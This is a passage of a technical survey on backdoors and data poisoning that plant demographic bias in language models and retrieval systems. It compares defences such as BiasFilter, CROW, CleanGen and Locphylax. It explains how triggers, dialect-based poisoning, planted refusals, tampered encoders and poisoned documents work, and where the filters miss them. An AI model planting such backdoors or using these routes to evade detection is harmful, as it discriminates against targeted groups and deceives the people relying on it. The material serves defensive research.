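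The result on GPT-3.5 may be better because it follows instructions better. When the experimenters replaced the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca with a 13-billion-parameter one, explicit instructions to be negative had a stronger effect, but the planted negative behaviour hardly changed. A current model might therefore obey a fairness instruction more reliably than either of the models tested. It might also learn more easily to ignore that instruction whenever the trigger is present, if the attacker trains it to do so. No one seems to have tested either possibility.

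Examples may work better than instructions. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds five correctly labelled examples per label to the prompt, each with a short explanation of the answer. The method was tested on backdoored Llama-2 7B, which classified film reviews by sentiment and questions by type. On the reviews, the attack success rates for four kinds of trigger fell from 69–100% to 10–53%, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. On the questions, three of the four rates fell to 0.2% or less and the other to 12%, but clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 to 8.6 points.

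The examples did not need to contain the trigger. They demonstrated the real task several times just before the input, which seems to have made the model rely less on the trigger. These backdoors affected every input alike, so the experiment didn't test what would happen to a gap between groups that appears only with the trigger. If the examples weakened the trigger for the target group, the gap would shrink. But if a defender drew most of the examples from other groups, they might help the target group less.

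### How an output filter works

An output filter checks the model's response and leaves the prompt unchanged. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks the text while the model is still writing, so the filter can drop a biased passage before the model continues from it.

The filter needs examples of fair and biased text. Cheng and colleagues began with 3,000 prompts about religion, gender, age and race, and turned each into a passage to continue and a conversation to answer. Five models responded to all 6,000, which gave 30,000 responses. GPT-4 scored each response for stereotyping, and the researchers paired the lowest- and highest-scoring responses to each prompt. They had GPT-4 score the pairs again, kept those that differed by at least 15 points, and had people check them, which left 4,195 pairs.

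They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO, the preference method described earlier. Here the trained model does not write anything. Its word probabilities serve as a score for text that another model has written:

reward = Σₖ wₖ · log(π(yₖ | x, y before k) / π₀(yₖ | x, y before k))

The sum runs over the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. π is the trained model, π₀ is the same model before training, and x is the prompt. If training lowered the probability of a token from 8% to 2%, the logarithm is −1.39, and that token lowers the reward. If training raised it from 5% to 10%, the logarithm is +0.69.

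The weight wₖ is one divided by the length of the text so far, so later tokens count for less. A stereotype in the last sentence of a long answer therefore has a much smaller effect on the total than the same words at the start.

In the main test, the model being debiased writes 128 tokens at a time. At each stage, the filter scores up to eight candidate continuations and keeps the four with the highest rewards. The model extends those four, and the process repeats up to a limit of 512 tokens. The candidate with the highest final reward becomes the answer. The method requires only text from the model, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4o.

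Cheng and colleagues compared BiasFilter with six other methods on four models, four social traits and two tasks, which makes 32 settings. The table gives each method's average bias score over all 32, as judged by GPT-4. Lower scores are better.

| Method | How it works | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 17.2 |
| Self-debiasing, reprompting | Asks the model to answer again without bias | 16.7 |
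| BiasDPO | Trains on fair and biased answers | 15.8 |
| DExperts | Adjusts word choice with a fair and a biased model | 15.8 |
| Self-debiasing, explanation | Has the model explain stereotypes first | 15.7 |
| RLRF | Trains on the model's own reflections | 15.1 |
| ARGS | Adjusts word choice with a reward model | 15.1 |
| BiasFilter | Discards low-reward continuations | 12.5 |

BiasFilter had the lowest score in 29 of the 32 settings. GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the filter may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. Scores from a separate classifier, which measures how favourably a text portrays a group, improved in 30 of the 32 settings, which somewhat eases this concern.

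### Filtering the output of a backdoored model

Cheng and colleagues did not test BiasFilter on a model with a backdoor. One clear limit there is that the filter can only choose among the continuations the model generates. If each of eight independent candidates is biased with probability p, the chance that all eight are biased is p⁸. At p = 50% that is 0.4%, so the filter nearly always has an unbiased option. At p = 90% it is 43%, and at p = 99% it is 92%, so with a reliable backdoor the filter could usually only pick the least biased of eight biased candidates.

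A filter that could refuse to return any answer would avoid this problem. BiasFilter as published ranks candidates and always returns one.

Some of the filter's weaker results on ordinary models look similar. In one part of a test with multi-turn dialogues, the user demands answers in a fixed format. Llama-2 7B gave biased responses in 88.5% of these dialogues, with or without the filter. Perhaps few of the candidate responses were fair, though the published figures don't include the discarded ones.

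The filter's main advantage is that it runs on a different model. Both kinds of self-debiasing rely on the suspect model itself, which either revises its answer or explains stereotypes before answering. The trigger is in the conversation throughout, so whatever produces the biased answer can also affect the revision or the explanation. A separate model has no reason to react to the trigger unless it shares the backdoor. (CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation, relies on a second model for the same reason.)

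Two models with different names can share a backdoor if both started from the same poisoned weights. BiasFilter's scoring model began as a public version of Llama 3 8B, and developers have built many other models from that family. If the starting weights had a backdoor, it would be in both π and π₀. On a triggered input, the two might then assign similarly high probabilities to the biased text, so their ratio would be close to 1 and the reward close to zero. The filter would neither favour nor penalise the biased text. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a filter from an unrelated model family with different training data.

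### When a dialect is the trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models to give stereotyped answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so the dialect itself is the trigger. A filter can only block bias that it detects, and this planted bias may be hard to detect.

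They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English (SAE) and scored the answers with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language. The toxicity scores in the table appear to run from 0 to 100.

| Poisoned examples | Share of data | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
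| 40 | 1% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

The first four rows use about 4,000 clean examples and the last three use 15,000.

At 5% poisoning, the toxicity gap between the dialects was 30.6 points in the 3B model and 12.3 in the 1B model. The gap was smaller in the 1B model partly because toxicity rose for Standard English, so the planted behaviour had spread beyond the trigger.

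The other results are erratic. In the 3B model, 50 poisoned examples had a much larger effect than 100 or 200 did with the same amount of clean data. The unpoisoned 3B model already had a gap of 4.5 points, and four of the six poisoned versions had a smaller one. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but in the last row the 1B model scored 66.1 and the 3B model 2.43. They give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so much of the pattern could be variation between training runs. The experiment shows that a dialect can work as a trigger, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how many poisoned examples that takes.

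Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the answers for ten stereotypes about Black people. It found them in up to 72% of the outputs, and still found them when toxicity was low. At 0.33% poisoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a toxicity score of 0.88, but GPT-4o found stereotypes in 38% of its answers. Abbas and colleagues take this as evidence that the poisoning produces politely worded stereotypes that a toxicity filter would miss.

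That may be true, but their figures cannot establish it, because they report GPT-4o's judgements only for poisoned models and only for prompts in AAVE. Without a rate for the clean models, no one can tell how many of the stereotypes came from the poisoning. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's answers with four poisoned examples and 42% with 200, and in 36% of Mistral 7B's answers with either number. A planted behaviour ought to become more common as poisoned examples are added, so GPT-4o might well have found stereotypes in about a third of the clean models' answers too.

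GPT-4o also received the dialect prompt and a list of stereotypes to choose from, which could have led it to find more of them. The 72% figure comes from the 3B model at 5% poisoning, the setting where that model's toxicity was highest, so a toxicity filter would probably have caught many of those answers.

BiasFilter's scoring model was trained on stereotypes rather than insults, so it would probably catch more politely worded stereotypes than Detoxify. But its training prompts name a group, and when dialect is the only sign of who is writing, an answer can be demeaning without mentioning one. If a user asks for career advice in AAVE and the language model suggests only jobs that need no qualifications, the advice looks harmless unless one knows what the model would have suggested to someone else.

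### Disparities that no single output reveals

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applicants out of 10 and interviews those who get at least 7. Two applicants have identical résumés apart from their names, and a backdoor lowers the target group's scores when the job advertisement contains the trigger.

| Applicant | Score, no trigger | Score, trigger | Comment, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
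| A (target group) | 8 | 6 | "Strong technical skills, but has led only small teams." |
| B (non-target group) | 8 | 8 | "Strong technical skills, and has led small teams." |

An output filter passes the results for both A and B because each contains a polite comment that doesn't refer to any group. Both comments are also true, since both applicants have led small teams, but only B gets an interview.

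A better classifier would not help, because the unfairness is the difference between the two results, and the filter checks only one at a time. The same applies when a model rejects a loan application or labels an abusive comment harmless, since either decision on its own could be a fair judgement or an ordinary mistake.

A planted refusal is equally hard to spot. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group while answering the same requests about others. With 1% of the data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused questions from one racial group, creating a 23-point gap in the share of questions answered. In a résumé pipeline, the model refused to summarise applications from graduates of one university, and the gap in selection rates was 27 points.

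Al Mamun and colleagues argue that the attack gets past output filters because it withholds text instead of producing harmful text. Cautious models are also supposed to refuse some requests, so a refusal alone is not grounds for blocking an output. In this attack, mentioning the targeted group is enough to trigger refusals. An ordinary audit that compared groups would find the difference in refusals, but it would miss one that also depended on a separate trigger.

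Finding such a gap would not prove that anyone planted it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models refuse requests at different rates depending on the group targeted, and write longer refusals when the group is men.

### Checking each input against its pair

Paired prompts supply the missing comparison. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) states that the model's distribution of outputs should stay about the same when only the group in the prompt changes.

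An auditor who writes the test prompts will almost certainly leave out an unknown trigger. An employer can instead run the comparison on real applications as they come in. When an application arrives, the system makes a copy with a name from another group and sends both versions to the model with the same job advertisement. If the advertisement contains the trigger, both prompts contain it. If the original scores 6 and the copy scores 8, the system can hold the decision for a person to review. The system can therefore measure a gap caused by the trigger even if nobody knows that a trigger exists.

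The check also works in the other direction. B's application scores 8, but a copy with a name from the target group scores 6. No one seems to have tried this on a backdoored model, so it is unknown how well it would work.

Running the model again on a copy of the text with the group changed would at least double the number of model calls, and each further group adds another call. The method also depends on the system finding everything in the text that reveals the group. Names and pronouns are easy to swap, but clubs, schools and dialect are much harder. If the backdoor responds to a women's chess club on the résumé, a copy with only the first name changed may get the same low score.

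The general instability that Seshadri and colleagues found in résumé ranking would also cause false alarms. A second copy with a different name from the same group would help to distinguish this instability from an effect of the group. If that copy also gets 6 while the copy with the other group's name gets 8, the difference is more likely due to the group than to the change of name itself.

The check would miss a backdoor that harms everyone equally. If the trigger lowered every applicant's score to 6, the original and all its copies would match, and the system would report no gap.

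## Removing the backdoor itself

A backdoor is a fault even if its trigger lowers every applicant's score equally. Backdoor removal aims to erase any planted behaviour, so a developer can attempt it without knowing which group the backdoor harms, or whether it singles out a group.

Kim and colleagues define successful removal by two conditions. For any input x and answer y:

p_after(y | x with the trigger) ≈ p_before(y | x)

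p_after(y | x) ≈ p_before(y | x)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives answer y before and after the repair. The repaired model should respond to a triggered input the way the old model responded to the same input without the trigger, and it should respond to clean inputs as before.

If both conditions hold exactly, the triggered gap equals the clean gap, even though neither condition is defined in terms of groups. In the backdoored RoBERTa classifier from BadFair, perfect removal would cut the triggered gap from 45.5 points to 3.15. The remaining gap is ordinary bias, which debiasing would still have to reduce.

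*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this definition almost literally, using the backdoored model's own behaviour on trigger-free inputs as the teacher for the repair. This works only if the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger. In the paper's tests, the attacks succeeded on 87% to 100% of triggered inputs. Without the trigger, the planted output appeared on at most 4% of the same prompts, except in one test with harmful requests, where it appeared on 18%. The paper attributes that exception to the model's own tendency to comply. If the backdoored model already treats groups unequally on trigger-free inputs, the repaired model would learn to do the same.

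### CROW: smoothing the changes between layers

Each layer of a language model changes a token's activations. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that in a backdoored Llama-2 model, the changes between early and middle layers were unusually abrupt when the trigger was present. A clean model showed no such jumps on the same inputs. CROW therefore trains the model to change its activations gradually from layer to layer.

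It measures abruptness with the cosine between a token's activations in neighbouring layers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

inconsistency = average over layers l and tokens t of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l−1, t))]

The defender has no triggered inputs to train on, so CROW makes a substitute. It takes a clean example and computes the inconsistency. It then finds which way to nudge the numbers that represent the input words so that the inconsistency rises, and moves each number by a small amount (0.1) in that direction. Finally, it runs the nudged example through the model and updates the weights to reduce:

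total loss = language loss on the clean example + α × inconsistency on the nudged example

The first term keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could reach zero inconsistency by having its layers do nothing.

The second term is meant to keep small disturbances from compounding across layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 20%, it would end up about 340 times its original size, but at 2% per layer it would less than double. By holding each layer's amplification near 1, CROW should stop a trigger from having a large effect on the output.

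The repair uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five attacks. The planted behaviour was either an insulting, negative answer or a refusal.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | Negative answer | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
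| Llama-2 13B | Refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Negative answer | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

These averages include some failures. After CROW, one refusal backdoor in Llama-2 13B still worked 25% of the time, and one in Llama-2 7B worked 19.6% of the time. Min and colleagues report that raising α by 1 brought the 7B figure below 3%. But a defender would only know to raise α after measuring the attack success rate, which requires the trigger. Min and colleagues also set α to 5.5 for negative answers and 11 for refusals, so they tuned the defence to a behaviour that a real defender would not know about. Always choosing a high α can make a model less helpful. In a coding model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, from 3.95 to 3.23.

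CROW may also have more trouble with a demographic backdoor than with these, because lowering one group's résumé scores from 8 to 6 changes the output much less than an insult or a blanket refusal does, and might not need an abrupt jump between layers. The 100 training examples are general instructions, and few are likely to concern the target group, so the training would mostly smooth the model's behaviour on text where a group-specific backdoor is inactive.

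### CleanGen: replacing suspicious tokens

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while the model generates text. It uses a second model, called the reference model, that the same attacker has not compromised. The reference model can be less capable than the suspect model, but both must split text into the same tokens.

The suspect model drafts four tokens. The reference model then computes, in a single pass, how probable it finds each one, and CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

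suspicion = P_suspect(token | text so far) / P_reference(token | text so far)

CleanGen discards the first token with a score of 20 or more and everything after it in the draft. The reference model writes a replacement token, and the suspect model continues from there. Suppose the suspect model gives an insulting word a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 1%. The score is 90, so CleanGen replaces the word. An ordinary word with probabilities of 60% and 30% has a score of 2 and stays.

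Across five attacks, CleanGen reduced success rates from 20–77% to 0–3%, with little change in helpfulness. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average. It took 1.85 times as long when drafting one token at a time, because the reference model had to run for every token, and 1.93 times as long when drafting 20, because CleanGen discarded so much of each draft. Success rates were at most 5% when the reference model had a different backdoor. Li and colleagues exclude the case where both models have the same backdoor, which could defeat CleanGen in the same way it could defeat BiasFilter.

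The threshold also limits how well CleanGen can catch demographic disparities. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Many unfair decisions have a higher probability than that under the reference model. Suppose a hiring model answers "yes" or "no", and the reference model would reject a certain applicant with a probability of 30%. If a backdoor makes the suspect model reject that applicant with certainty, the score is 1 / 0.3, or 3.3, and CleanGen would let every such rejection through. The lowest threshold that Li and colleagues tested was 5, which would also miss it, and a lower one would mean that the weaker model generates more of the text.

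The same limit may explain an uneven result in a comparison by Min and colleagues. On Llama-2 7B, CleanGen eliminated all five backdoors that produced negative answers, but those that produced refusals still worked 11% to 67% of the time. With CROW, the refusal backdoors worked 0.5% to 19.6% of the time. A reference model with safety training could well give the opening words of a refusal a probability above 5%. This matters for fairness because a planted refusal can be the demographic harm, as in the medical chatbot that stopped answering one racial group.

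### Both methods against planted opinions

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of the two methods, with more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat. In the paper, "bias" means positive or negative sentiment about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, so the results apply to demographic disparities only by analogy.

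The attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, from 5% to 100% in the tests. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13.

Virtual prompt injection, plain fine-tuning and DPO use the topic itself as the trigger, while the other two attacks, CBA and EmbedX, use particular words. Each attack has two versions, one in which the model learns to give only the planted answer and one in which it learns to give an ordinary answer followed by the planted one. The table gives averages for the two versions when the planted opinion was negative, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

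| Attack | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | – | – | – | – |
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.46, 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.46, 0.46 |
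| CBA | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.45, 0.45 |

(The paper prints averages of about 0.24 for MMLU after CleanGen in the fine-tuning and DPO rows. That must be a mistake, since every individual score is at least 0.44, so the table uses averages of the individual scores.)

CROW did little on average against virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack, but its effect varied widely by topic. In the second version, negativity fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for abortion but rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for Biden and from 0.50 to 0.54 for OpenAI. A removal method could similarly worsen bias against one demographic group while reducing bias on average.

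CROW also damaged the models. It lowered Llama-2's MMLU score from 0.46 to 0.29. Guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so the model lost most of the ability that the test measures.

Min and colleagues got a very different result with the same kind of attack. CROW reduced the success rate of a backdoor that made a model negative about Biden from 38.1% to 0.6%. They poisoned only 1% of the data, which may have produced a weaker backdoor. But Das and colleagues found little improvement even at 5%, where Biden's score went from 0.45 to 0.40 in the first version and from 0.53 to 0.45 in the second. The studies also used different measures, since Min and colleagues counted successful attacks while Das and colleagues averaged a rating. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, and until someone resolves it, a developer shouldn't count on CROW to remove a planted opinion.

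CleanGen came close to the unmodified model in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test conditions were favourable, because the reference model was the original Llama-2, which the attacker had started from. A developer who has that model could often just use it. The suspect model is worth defending only if its fine-tuning added something useful. If the reference model lacks that fine-tuning, CleanGen may flag some of the useful answers as suspicious. CleanGen also has to keep two models in memory, which roughly doubles the hardware needed.

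### When removal overshoots

Planting a positive opinion hardly worked, probably because Llama-2 was already positive about all three topics. The models with a positive CBA backdoor had negativity scores of 0.11 and 0.12. After CROW, they scored 0.14 and 0.15, slightly more negative than the unmodified model. Das and colleagues call this over-correction and suggest that the backdoor had changed the model so little that trying to reverse it went too far.

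Their detailed figures allow another explanation: CROW may make these models somewhat more negative about abortion whichever opinion the attacker planted. Nearly all of the increase is in answers about abortion, where models given the first version of the attack ended up at 0.18 after CROW. Models with a *negative* CBA backdoor about abortion also ended up at 0.18. It would be a coincidence for both to end at the same level if CROW had gone too far in one case and not far enough in the other. Running CROW on the unmodified model would help to settle this, but Das and colleagues don't report that test.

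DPO is also cited as a case of over-correction, where the score rose from 0.15 to 0.19 in one version. But even before CROW, that model was more negative than the unmodified one, so it had no positive bias to correct.

Over-correction would be easy to miss in a demographic test that reports only absolute gaps. If a trigger gives one group a 4-point advantage and removing the backdoor turns this into a 4-point disadvantage, the absolute gap is 4 points before and after. A test of removal should therefore report which group is ahead.

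### Using known backdoors against unknown ones

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, remove an unknown backdoor by first adding two of their own. Their method, Locphylax, trains the suspect model to give a stock phrase in response to two triggers that the defender has chosen. A second loss term pulls the final-layer activations for these two triggers together:

total loss = loss for learning the new backdoors + α × distance between their activations

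Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger tends to join this cluster, although the defender never uses it in training. The model then often responds to the attacker's trigger with the defender's stock phrase. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give correct answers when the two known triggers appear. This correction also works on the attacker's trigger because it now produces much the same activations as the known ones.

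In tests on film reviews, with triggers ranging from a word to a paragraph, the method cut the average attack success rate from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral 7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the rates at 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively.

A related experiment suggests that the choice of known backdoor matters. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did unlearning backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived unless the training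 targeted them directly. Training for as long on clean text had no effect on any backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning carries over better from one backdoor to another when removing each one changes the model's activations in similar ways.

A defender worried about demographic harm might therefore do best to plant a group-specific backdoor and then remove it, though neither paper tests this. The known triggers in Locphylax work on every input, and it is unclear whether a trigger that works for only one group would cluster with them. If it did so only when the text concerned that group, the correction might still reach the texts where the backdoor causes harm.

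Removal is more direct for a defender who already knows the trigger. Kim and colleagues compare activations with and without the trigger, compute the direction in which they differ, and edit the weights so that the layers can no longer write along that direction. Because this direction overlaps with the model's refusal directions, the edit alone made their models answer harmful requests more often, so they protected four refusal directions during the edit. A demographic backdoor could similarly overlap with whatever the model uses to treat groups equally, in which case removing it could widen the clean gap.

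### An earlier method that resets suspicious weights

The idea of one repair for both backdoors and bias is older than any of these methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, purify the weights of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers by comparing them with the original public model. For each weight i, they compute:

r = (change in weight i during fine-tuning)² / (sensitivity of the clean-data loss to weight i)

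Fine-tuning is expected to change weights that matter for the clean task. A weight that changed a lot but matters little for that task has a high r, and may have changed because of the backdoor. The method converts r into a probability that the weight is clean and keeps only that fraction of the change. For example, if a weight went from 0.20 to 0.50 and has a 10% chance of being clean, its new value is 0.23. The defender then fine-tunes the purified model on a small clean dataset.

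Averaged over four datasets, attack success rates fell from about 99% to between 18% and 32%. Accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from around 92% to 86%. The planted "bias" in these experiments was a word or sentence that pushed the classifier towards one label, so the results don't show the effect on differences between demographic groups.

For the bias tests, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the affected inputs rather than attack success. Accuracy is more informative because it shows whether the model answers correctly again. It was 43.75% before the repair, the same score a model would get on these datasets by giving every input the same label. After the repair it was 84% to 86%, close to the accuracy on clean inputs.

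### Why low attack success does not mean repair

An attack success rate measures how often the attacker's chosen output appears, but not what the model produces instead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model refuse requests with a fixed sentence, and after removal the model refuses in different words. A test that searches for the original sentence would count this as complete success, although the user still gets no help. Bouger and colleagues use this kind of exact match for their two fixed-sentence backdoors.

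After the first stage of Locphylax, the model often responds to the attacker's trigger with the defender's stock phrase. The attack success rate could already be close to zero at that point, even though the answers would be useless. The second stage should restore correct answers, but in their main results Lin and colleagues report accuracy only for clean reviews.

A removal method can also lower attack success by damaging the model. For example, a model would pass a test for insults if it could no longer write a coherent one. Kim and colleagues therefore also measure general ability, safety and how far the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts have shifted. These checks would reveal such damage, but they still don't compare the model's behavior across groups.

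### Scoring removal by the triggered gap

Suppose a moderation model is tested on abusive comments, half about the target group and half about other groups, and labels every comment correctly unless the backdoor makes it answer "harmless". Its accuracy for each group is then 100% minus the attack success rate for that group. The table compares three possible results of removing the backdoor.

| Result | Attack success, target group | Attack success, other groups | Average attack success | Triggered gap |
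|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
| Both rates fall by 30 points | 60% | 0% | 30% | 60 points |
| Both rates fall by half | 45% | 15% | 30% | 30 points |
| Only the target group's rate falls | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

All three repairs halve the average attack success rate, so they would look equally good if a paper reported only this average. But if a repair lowers the rate by 30 points for both the target group and other groups, the gap between them stays the same. The model then catches all triggered abuse of other groups but still misses 60% of triggered abuse of the target group.

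Evaluators should therefore score removal by the triggered gap, at least when the concern is discrimination. The gap isn't sufficient alone, because in the last row it is zero while the model still misses 30% of triggered abuse. Accuracy on triggered inputs for each group would show both the gap and the missed abuse. The test set should also include harmless comments, since otherwise a model that labels everything toxic would get a perfect score.

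No one seems to have reported these figures for CROW, CleanGen or Locphylax. Researchers who test a removal method could measure them, because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. They would need a group-specific backdoor, test inputs labelled by group, and more inputs than they often use. The masked diffusion paper, for example, uses 100 prompts per setting. With 50 prompts per group, the standard error of the gap could be as high as 10 points, too large to tell a repaired model from one with a 15-point gap.

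## Disparities planted in the retrieval system

CROW, CleanGen and Locphylax all defend against a backdoor in the language model. Many systems also retrieve documents for the model to read before it answers. An attacker can plant a disparity in the retriever, in which case the language model itself may have no backdoor to remove.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has three main parts. A document store holds texts, each with a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its meaning. A query encoder turns the user's question into a vector of the same kind. The system picks the few documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and a language model, called the generator, reads them and writes the answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this as two steps, given here in slightly simplified form:

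documents = the k texts d in D with the highest similarity between E(q) and E(d)

answer = F(q, documents, instructions)

Here q is the question, E the encoder, D the document store and F the generator. Debiasing the generator changes only F. If an attacker has tampered with E or D, the debiased generator still receives the documents the attacker wants it to read, and RAG is designed to make the generator rely on them.

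Retrieval can treat groups differently even without an attacker. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) added irrelevant demographic cues to questions. In 28.5% of tests, the cue changed the retrieved documents enough to count as a fairness violation. The rate for the whole system was as high as 33%.

Tran and colleagues list two attacks that specifically target fairness: BiasRAG, a backdoor with a trigger, and BRRA, which has no trigger.

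### BiasRAG: a backdoor in the query encoder

Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, assume that a developer downloads a query encoder that an attacker has tampered with. As in BadFair, the backdoor depends on both a trigger and a target group. If a question contains the trigger and concerns the target group, the encoder moves the question's vector towards words that express a stereotype. Otherwise, the vector should stay close to the relevant documents. The attacker later gets documents that reinforce the stereotype into the store, for example by posting them on a website that the system collects text from.

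The main experiments used GPT-3.5 as the generator. The attack success rate in the table is the percentage-point increase in the share of answers containing a word from a list of biased terms, compared with a clean system.

| Task | Target group, trigger | Other groups, trigger | Target group, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended text | 90.1 | 6.9 | 22.0 |
| Question answering | 75.1 | 12.7 | 15.2 |

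The trigger created a gap of 83 points between groups in open-ended text and 62 points in question answering. Among religious groups, the attack succeeded on 83% to 89% of triggered questions about Jewish people and 6% to 10% of those about Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. When the target group was women, elderly people or African Americans, it succeeded on 68% to 78% of triggered questions.

These rates may overstate the harm. The published list of stereotype words includes "strong", "honest" and "kind", so some of the increase could be a change in vocabulary rather than in prejudice.

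A generator with more safety training did not make the attack less successful. The attack succeeded 64% of the time with GPT-2, which has no such training, and 80% of the time with GPT-4. GPT-4 probably makes better use of the documents it receives, including the poisoned ones. Bagwe and colleagues didn't test a generator debiased with any of the methods described so far, so this is only indirect evidence about debiasing.

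### How well BiasRAG hides and how long it lasts

Bagwe and colleagues describe BiasRAG as undetectable under standard fairness evaluations, but their figures make that doubtful. Even without the trigger, the share of answers containing biased words about the target group was 22 percentage points higher than in a clean system. For derogatory language about women, the increase was 33 points. BadFair, by comparison, raised the gap between groups by less than one point when the trigger was absent. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger might well notice BiasRAG by comparing answers about different groups. The size of BiasRAG's gap without the trigger is unknown, though, because Bagwe and colleagues give no untriggered rate for the other groups.

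The tampered encoder also performed worse on ordinary questions, placing a correct document in the top five for 82% of them, compared with 90% for the clean encoder.

Both parts of the attack contribute to its success rate, which was 59% with only the poisoned documents and 61% with only the tampered encoder. A developer who cleans the document store or replaces the encoder, but not both, may therefore remove only a third of the effect.

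Replacing the encoder should at least make the rest easier to see. BiasRAG changes only how the system encodes questions, so the original public encoder would still work with the stored document vectors. When Bagwe and colleagues left out the tampering, the poisoned documents raised the rate of biased answers by 49 points even without the trigger, which an ordinary audit should catch. (The figure with only the tampered encoder is 54 points. That is hard to explain, since adding poisoned documents then appears to make untriggered answers fairer.)

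The attack succeeded 59% of the time after 10 steps of further training and 60% after 20 steps. Twenty steps is very little training, so these results don't show that the backdoor would survive a realistic update.

Three general defences barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 59% with no defence, 61% with the question rewritten, 63% with the data filtered and 57% with improbable-looking text removed. Bagwe and colleagues don't explain why the undefended rate is 59% here and 90% in the main experiment. They also report no results for other groups, so the defences' effect on the triggered gap is unknown. They recommend but did not test several further measures, including rewriting mentions of protected attributes and scanning finished answers for unfairness.

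Defences against ordinary poisoning may not cover this case either. *RAGuard* (2026) aims to keep false facts out of answers and excludes triggered backdoors from its scope. It warns that a backdoor built to give the same wrong answer consistently could evade the defence.

### BRRA: poisoned documents without a trigger

BRRA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, amplifies bias for anyone who asks about the chosen topic. The attacker writes credible-looking documents that support a stereotype, adds them to the retrieval store and shifts their vectors towards those of the expected questions so that they rank first. Biased answers then become the basis for new poisoned documents. Shifting the vectors requires access to the system's index, which an attacker doesn't get by publishing a web page.

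Poisoned documents reached the generator on every question in one set of tests. On positively framed BBQ questions about gender (such as who is good at maths), the share of stereotyped answers rose from 5–33% to 53–80% across four models.

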